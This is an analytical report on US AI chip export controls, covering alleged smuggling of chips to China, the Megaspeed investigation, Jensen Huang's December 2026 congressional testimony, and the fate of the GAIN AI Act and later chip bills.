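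By November 2026 the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors, according to a joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026). The dollar total is an allegation by departments that were defending their record at the time, and it covers semiconductors in general, but it is much larger than anything Anthropic had claimed.

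Court cases cover only the smuggling that investigators discover. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, tried to estimate the rest in June 2025. They thought smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That is nearly three times the number of H100s that the Diffusion Rule would have let a typical Tier 2 country buy over three years. The range is too wide to give the middle figure much weight on its own, but even 10,000 chips is a serious quantity.

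### Megaspeed

The case that did most damage to Nvidia's position concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought its chips. No court has found that Megaspeed diverted any of them. The joint statement gives this sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The Commerce Department starts investigating Megaspeed for possible export violations |
| May 2025 | Its investigators ask Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
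| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list |
| June 2025 | BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspect Megaspeed and interview its chief executive |
| After June 2025 | The Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation |

Huang's denial came in the same month as the request for records. The statement does not give the day, so he may have spoken before Nvidia received the request, or without knowing about it.

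Nvidia has a fair point about what Washington told it. The Commerce Department never put Megaspeed on the Entity List, its blacklist. Nvidia says it never received an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a company that it needs a licence to supply a particular customer. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Nvidia describes its block on Megaspeed as voluntary. If officials had suspected Megaspeed since 2024, they could have acted sooner. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for not blacklisting the company earlier.

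Accounts differ on why the Commerce Department stopped its own inquiry into Megaspeed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, relays a New York Times report that connects the halt to Nvidia's lawyer. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) attributes it to the Justice Department, which is closer to the official version, though both accounts could be true. EconoTimes knew of no charges against Nvidia or Megaspeed as of 11 November 2026.

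The most serious allegation is that Megaspeed's chips reached China. At the Senate hearing in December, Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said the chips were "reportedly" turning up in a data centre project in Shanghai. She also accused Huang of lying when he said he had counted every one of Megaspeed's chips. Her remarks appear in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*, an unofficial transcript (Decoding Fox News, 2026). She was relying on press reports, which the criminal investigation may or may not confirm.

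The Diffusion Rule would have come too late to make much difference to Megaspeed's purchases. Singapore was in Tier 2, so large orders would have needed a licence, and BIS already had suspicions that could have led it to refuse. But companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, and Nvidia cut Megaspeed off the next month.

### Did any of the smuggling run through the Gulf?

Chips from the Gulf deals are not known to have reached China in any publicly documented case. Megaspeed operated from Singapore, and the Singapore fraud charges also concerned Southeast Asia. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, named Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand when he described Chinese developers using American chips remotely.

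In January 2025 an unnamed source told Reuters that organised chip smuggling to China was coming from the UAE, as well as Malaysia and Singapore. The source named no company and gave no quantity, and the claim predates the Gulf deals that Nvidia welcomed that May.

This counts only slightly in favour of the Gulf deals. The United States authorised the first big shipments only in November 2025. Investigators had been looking into Megaspeed for about two years before the case became a public scandal, so one clean year in the Gulf is still weak evidence.

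### What Huang told Congress

Nvidia reinstated Huang as chief executive within weeks of his resignation, before he testified. Members of Congress wanted to ask him about smuggling, Megaspeed and his personal relationship with Megaspeed's former chief executive, whom US officials suspect of spying for China.

Jensen Huang first gave a closed interview to two House committees on 1 December 2026. In his prepared statement, he said Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China "to the best of my knowledge". According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), he could not say how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks Nvidia had made or why it had stopped selling. He said he had relied on Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, for export compliance.

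The Republican majority wrote that Huang did not deny reports of smuggling but refused to say whether he stood by his 2025 statement. Gregory Meeks, the committee's top Democrat, said Huang had admitted that some Nvidia chips had gone to China. The Republicans later released the transcript, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) counts 138 uses of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know". The count makes him look evasive, but it is weak evidence of what Nvidia knew.

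Huang gave a clearer answer to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. When Scott asked whether smuggling was taking place, Huang said, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He explained that Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which build them into machines for data centres and cloud companies, and that there are "sources of leakages" along the way. His account is close to what Anthropic described in April 2025 and contradicts what he said that May.

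Huang still denied that Nvidia was at fault. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believed Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought "was diverting or would divert" them to China. He was denying knowing involvement, but he did not rule out sales to customers Nvidia wrongly trusted. He was more cautious about Megaspeed than he had been two days earlier, saying only that he "did not believe" it was diverting chips and that Nvidia was still investigating.

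His denial has some support. On the day of the hearing, a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Anthropic had not accused Nvidia of knowingly supplying smugglers either.

Nvidia announced most of its new safeguards just before he testified, according to Dille's *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (2026). It created a chief compliance officer and a vice president of global intelligence, and its board set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls. The company has also halved its list of approved buyers in Asia and tightened its checks in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan, according to Zawya's *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown, FT reports*. Nvidia would have had little reason to turn away so many customers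 if it still believed there was no diversion.

The most useful addition may be Fleet Intelligence, a technology that helps verify a chip's identity and location, even after Nvidia's direct customer resells it. Huang acknowledged that some customers and countries might refuse to use it. Knowing a chip's location also does not identify the person using it. When Senator Andy Kim asked about companies that rent out computing power, Huang replied that the users were "not my customers" and that identifying them was "a real problem for the world, for us".

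## Why did Nvidia fight the GAIN AI Act, and what followed?

The GAIN AI Act threatened Nvidia's sales to China far more than its sales to the Gulf. Two US senators proposed it in September 2025 to make chipmakers offer advanced AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China and certain other countries. Nvidia attacked the act as a return of the AI Diffusion Rule, but the act had no country caps, and a November version did not restrict sales to G42 or Humain. Congress left the act out of that year's defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to put a stricter chip measure into the next NDAA.

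### What the bill required

Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, filed the bill as an amendment to the NDAA. Under the text in the Congressional Record's *SA 3714* (2025), a company seeking a licence to sell to one of the targeted countries would have to certify three things:

1. It had publicly offered the chips to American buyers on the same terms, given them at least 15 business days to respond and put them ahead of the foreign customer.
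2. It had no backlog of American orders for those chips or comparable ones, and did not expect the sale to cause one or to use up production capacity that American buyers needed.
3. It was not giving foreign customers better prices or terms.

BIS would have to refuse any application without the certification. The backlog condition was the strictest because it could block a sale to China even if nobody in America wanted those chips, as long as an American company was still waiting for a similar chip. A right of first refusal would allow that sale.

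Banks, Warren and four other senators introduced a revised version as a separate bill on 6 November. The U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) narrowed the backlog condition to documented orders that the seller could not fill within normal delivery times. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, had drafted a companion bill a week earlier. The U.S. House of Representatives' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) covered the same chips and countries but gave BIS 120 days instead of 90 to write the detailed rules.

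Some accounts of the autumn text, such as Reason's *The GAIN AI Act Looks More Like Protectionism Than National Security* (2025) and a law firm's note on Mondaq, list a fourth condition, that foreign buyers promise not to use the chips to compete with American companies outside their home market. Neither the September amendment nor the November bill contains this condition.

Gizmodo's *Nvidia Is Not Happy With the Gain AI Act, Says As Much* quoted the bill's best-known threshold, a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. The September text used that number only in a non-binding statement urging BIS to refuse licences for the most powerful chips. Its binding definition started at 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with higher performance per unit of area. The November bill kept those limits and added a threshold of 4,800 for chips of any size.

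Both versions also covered chips with fast memory, regardless of their TPP. This mattered a great deal to Nvidia because of the H20, the weaker chip it had designed for China. The H20 has a TPP just under 2,400, but its memory bandwidth is about 4,000 gigabytes a second, above the bill's limit of 1,400. The Trump administration had blocked H20 sales in April 2025 and then reversed its decision. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* describes the bill as an attempt to deal with that reversal.

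### Would it have affected Gulf sales?

The September version of the GAIN AI Act would have required a licence for every country outside a few favoured groups. The UAE and Saudi Arabia were not in those groups, though BIS already required licences for both. Sellers would also have had to put American buyers first when selling to countries under a comprehensive US arms embargo or to any "country of concern", meaning one that the Director of National Intelligence judged to be hosting, or intending to host, a military or intelligence facility linked to an embargoed country. *House/Senate Advance AI Provisions Via NDAA, Kicking Off Conference Process* (Pagano, Rickhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the same definition in the version the Senate passed.

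This was a real risk for the UAE. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that US intelligence agencies suspected China of building a military facility at a port near Abu Dhabi. The UAE denied ever planning to host a Chinese base. If the director had concluded otherwise, Nvidia would have had to offer the chips meant for G42 to American buyers first.

The November bill removed that risk by replacing the intelligence judgement with a fixed list of embargoed and terrorism-sponsoring countries, plus Hong Kong and Macau. Fedasiuk (2025), in *The White House Risks Squandering Its Own AI Leadership*, counts China and 24 others. The UAE and Saudi Arabia are not on the list. The bill would still have covered a Chinese company's subsidiary in Dubai, because coverage depended on where a buyer's parent company had its headquarters.

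The revised bill might even have helped Nvidia sell more chips for use in the Gulf. It exempted "trusted United States persons" from some licence requirements when they installed chips in their own data centres abroad. To qualify, a company had to meet security standards, submit to annual audits, limit ownership from countries of concern to 10 per cent and keep at least half its computing power in the United States. Fedasiuk thought this would remove much of the licensing delay for American cloud companies building in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh. He lists the "regional stability" section of the export regulations among those the exemption would lift, but the bill cites a different section, so Congress might have had to correct the text for the exemption to work as he describes. G42 and Humain could not have used the exemption because they are foreign companies.

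### Was it another Diffusion Rule?

Nvidia called the bill "another variation of the AI Diffusion Rule". In a statement quoted in *'Doomer science fiction'* (Tom's Hardware, 2025), it said the earlier rule was "self-defeating" and "based on doomer science fiction". The "science fiction" label was only partly fair. BIS had justified the rule by warning that advanced AI could help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks and strengthen hostile militaries and surveillance. Some of those warnings concerned what future models might do, but the smuggling and remote access that the rule was meant to curb were already happening.

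The comparison between the two measures holds up better for the September version than for the November one:

| | Diffusion Rule | GAIN AI Act, September 2025 | GAIN AI Act, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on chips per country | Yes, for about 120 countries | No | No |
| American buyers come first | No | Ahead of embargoed countries and those judged to host their bases | Ahead of buyers from China and 24 other countries |
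| Poland and Switzerland | Capped | No licence needed | No licence needed under the bill |
| G42 and Humain | Capped, unless approved as operators | Licence needed; American buyers first only after an intelligence finding | No new restriction |
| American cloud companies abroad | Approval, with half their computing power kept at home | No special treatment | Exempt from some licences, with half their computing power kept at home |

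A cap limits what a country can buy even when chips are plentiful. Priority for American buyers restricts exports only while Americans want the same chips, so China might have received none in a shortage and many in a glut. Like the AI Diffusion Rule, the September version of the bill required licences for much of the world. The closest match in the November version was a condition that American cloud companies seeking an exemption keep half their computing power in the United States, which did not apply to Nvidia.

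Trade lawyer Thomas Howell's paper for CSIS, *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI*, also argues that the bill would revive key features of the rule. Part of his comparison is mistaken. He says the rule made chip companies reserve half their production for domestic users, but the 50 per cent requirement applied to where data-centre operators placed their computing power.

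Nvidia also warned that the bill would affect "any industry that uses mainstream computing chips". The complaint was reasonable in September, when the text made no exception for powerful gaming cards. The November bill excluded chips not designed or marketed for data centres.

### Did exports leave American buyers short?

An Nvidia spokesperson said, "We never deprive American customers in order to serve the rest of the world." Supporters of the bill thought Nvidia could not avoid doing so while chips were scarce. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that every advanced chip sold abroad was one that the United States could not use. Gregory Allen of CSIS, the think tank that published Howell's critique, told Transformer that since 2022 customers had wanted far more Nvidia chips than its manufacturer, TSMC, could produce. He said any extra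 sales to China would have left fewer chips for buyers elsewhere, especially in America.

Huang had given the bill's supporters some help when he said on an earnings call that summer, "The buzz is, everything is sold out." Nvidia later said that he was referring to chips rented in the cloud, not to its own stock, and that selling H20s had no effect on its supply of other products. Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supported the bill, replied that the H20 used the same components and factories as Nvidia's better chips, so Nvidia could in theory make Blackwells for Americans instead.

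The biggest American buyers pointed to limits other than chip supply. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) quotes Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, saying in October 2025 that the company had been short of "the space or the power", not chips. Amazon's chief executive, Andrew Jassy, thought the bottleneck might be power at the time and chips later. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had said in July that there were more than enough chips for the next couple of years.

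Carson's claim is therefore too strong, because an American company can't use an extra chip if it has nowhere to plug it in. Nvidia's claim is also too strong, because large cloud companies can sign contracts years ahead, and their comments are weak evidence about the start-ups and universities that the bill was meant to help. But many start-ups rent their computing power, so if cloud companies lack electricity, giving a start-up first refusal on a shipment of chips will not shorten its wait by much.

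Microsoft and Amazon nevertheless backed the bill, according to Fedasiuk. Both were saying that power was a more pressing constraint than chips, so they probably cared more about the easier route to building data centres abroad than about first refusal on chips bound for China. Smaller buyers had a reason to keep quiet. Chris MacKenzie of Carson's group told Transformer that Nvidia could move a company that spoke out "to the back of the line".

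Brookings opposed the bill, although Amazon and Microsoft supported it and Brookings discloses that it receives money from both. It argued that foreign customers would pay less for American chips if an American buyer could take over any deal at the last minute. It also thought officials could too easily second-guess a seller's forecast that no backlog would develop over the next 12 months. The forecasting objection is a good one, because chip production depends on factories that Nvidia does not control. Brookings's warning that sellers would have to publish details of pending deals is weaker, because the November bill would not have required them to disclose prices, contract terms, delivery schedules or customers' names.

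### How the bill failed

The Senate passed the NDAA, which included the GAIN AI Act, by 77 votes to 20 on 9 October 2025. The vote was on the entire defence bill, and senators had added the chip provision in a package of amendments they considered uncontroversial, as Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) explains. The margin therefore shows little about how many of them would have voted for the provision alone.

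The House version of the NDAA had no equivalent of the GAIN AI Act, because an attempt by Moolenaar and the Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi to add one never reached a floor vote. Negotiators from the two chambers therefore had to decide whether to keep the measure. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had been urging Senate Republicans since September to drop it, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). By late November, the White House was reportedly lobbying Congress to reject it.

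Huang met Trump and Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2025. He told reporters that the bill was "even more detrimental" to the United States than the Diffusion Rule. That was true for Nvidia's business in China, where the Diffusion Rule had changed almost nothing. Also, if Congress had passed the bill, Trump could not have withdrawn the requirement as he had withdrawn Biden's regulation. The claim was wrong for most other countries, because the bill would not have imposed the caps that Nvidia had fought in January.

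Congressional leaders released the final NDAA four days later without the GAIN AI Act. The next day Trump announced his decision on H200 sales to China. He signed the NDAA on 18 December (Wilson, 2025, *FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*).

### Nvidia's influence and the White House's

Nvidia came late to lobbying, and its disclosed spending rose from $500,000 in 2023 to millions of dollars a year by 2025. These totals do little to explain what happened to the GAIN AI Act, because lobbying reports list the bills a company discussed but not how much it spent on each. The reports also can't measure the value of a chief executive's meetings with the president.

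The White House had its own reasons to oppose the bill. Sacks wanted the world to run on American technology and judged export controls partly by their effect on American market share. He argued that delays and paperwork would hand customers to Huawei. Huang had been making the same arguments to the administration for months. Transformer links Trump's reversal on the H20 to Huang's lobbying at Mar-a-Lago, the president's Florida home.

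So Nvidia may have both helped shape the White House's view and benefited from it, and their influence on the bill cannot be fully separated. Nvidia seems to have needed the administration's help. The bill passed the Senate even though the Semiconductor Industry Association had also campaigned against it. It then failed in negotiations, when the president's party controlled both chambers and the White House had made its opposition known.

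### The chip bills of 2026

Fedasiuk had warned that Congress would reply to the bill's defeat with something blunter, and it did. Banks was still promoting the GAIN AI Act in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chip Controls Must Pass Congress, China Hawk Banks Urges* (2026), but he and Warren were soon pushing three other measures. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported in July that all three would go into a package of amendments to the Senate's next NDAA:

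- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for 18 months, cut from two years in an earlier version. It would also give Congress a say in chip exports to those countries. Shilov, in *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports*, describes this as a veto.
- The Chip Security Act would require companies to track their AI chips abroad, to make smuggling harder.
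- The MATCH Act would press American allies to restrict sales of chip-making equipment to China.

Unlike the GAIN AI Act, the AI Overwatch Act would stop Nvidia from selling its best chips to China even if no American buyer wanted them. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that Nvidia and its rival AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions. As of July, the White House had not taken a public position on the three bills.

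A fourth proposal, the Remote Access Security Act, dealt with Chinese companies that rent chips instead of buying them. The House passed it in January 2026. It would let BIS require a licence for the rental itself, although BIS had long held that renting out chips was not an export. The regulation that BIS issued that November addressed the same problem by restricting exports of chips to data centres that rent to Chinese companies.

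Its limit of 12 million TPP is low, at less than 1 per cent of the computing power that the US government authorised for G42 and Humain in November 2025. But the licence requirement depends on what the exporter knows about the data centre's customers, and Nvidia often sells through other companies.

The measures would affect Gulf data centres in different ways:

| Measure | Effect in the Gulf | Position in early December 2026 |
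|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | No ban on sales to G42 or Humain | Leaders had agreed to include it in the NDAA |
| Chip Security Act | Sellers would have to track chips installed there | In the Senate's July package |
| MATCH Act | None on AI chips | In the Senate's July package |
| Remote Access Security Act | BIS could require licences for renting chips to Chinese companies | Passed by the House in January |
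| BIS remote-access rule | Licence needed for chips if Chinese companies will use more than 12 million TPP | In force since 19 November |

The AI Overwatch Act's definition of a country of concern explains the first row. The text that its sponsor offered in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) lets the secretary of state add only countries that were under a US arms embargo on 1 January 2026. The Chip Security Act might eventually make exports to the Gulf easier, because a version in the U.S. House of Representatives asks the government to consider loosening limits on where companies can send chips with security features.

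Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the bills for the first time on 3 December 2026, the day Huang testified to the committee about smuggling, according to a report carried in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures in the defense bill, and that Scott's was the last approval they needed. Both chambers still had to pass the final text and Trump had to sign it. Nvidia could keep applying to sell the older H200 to China even if the bill became law.
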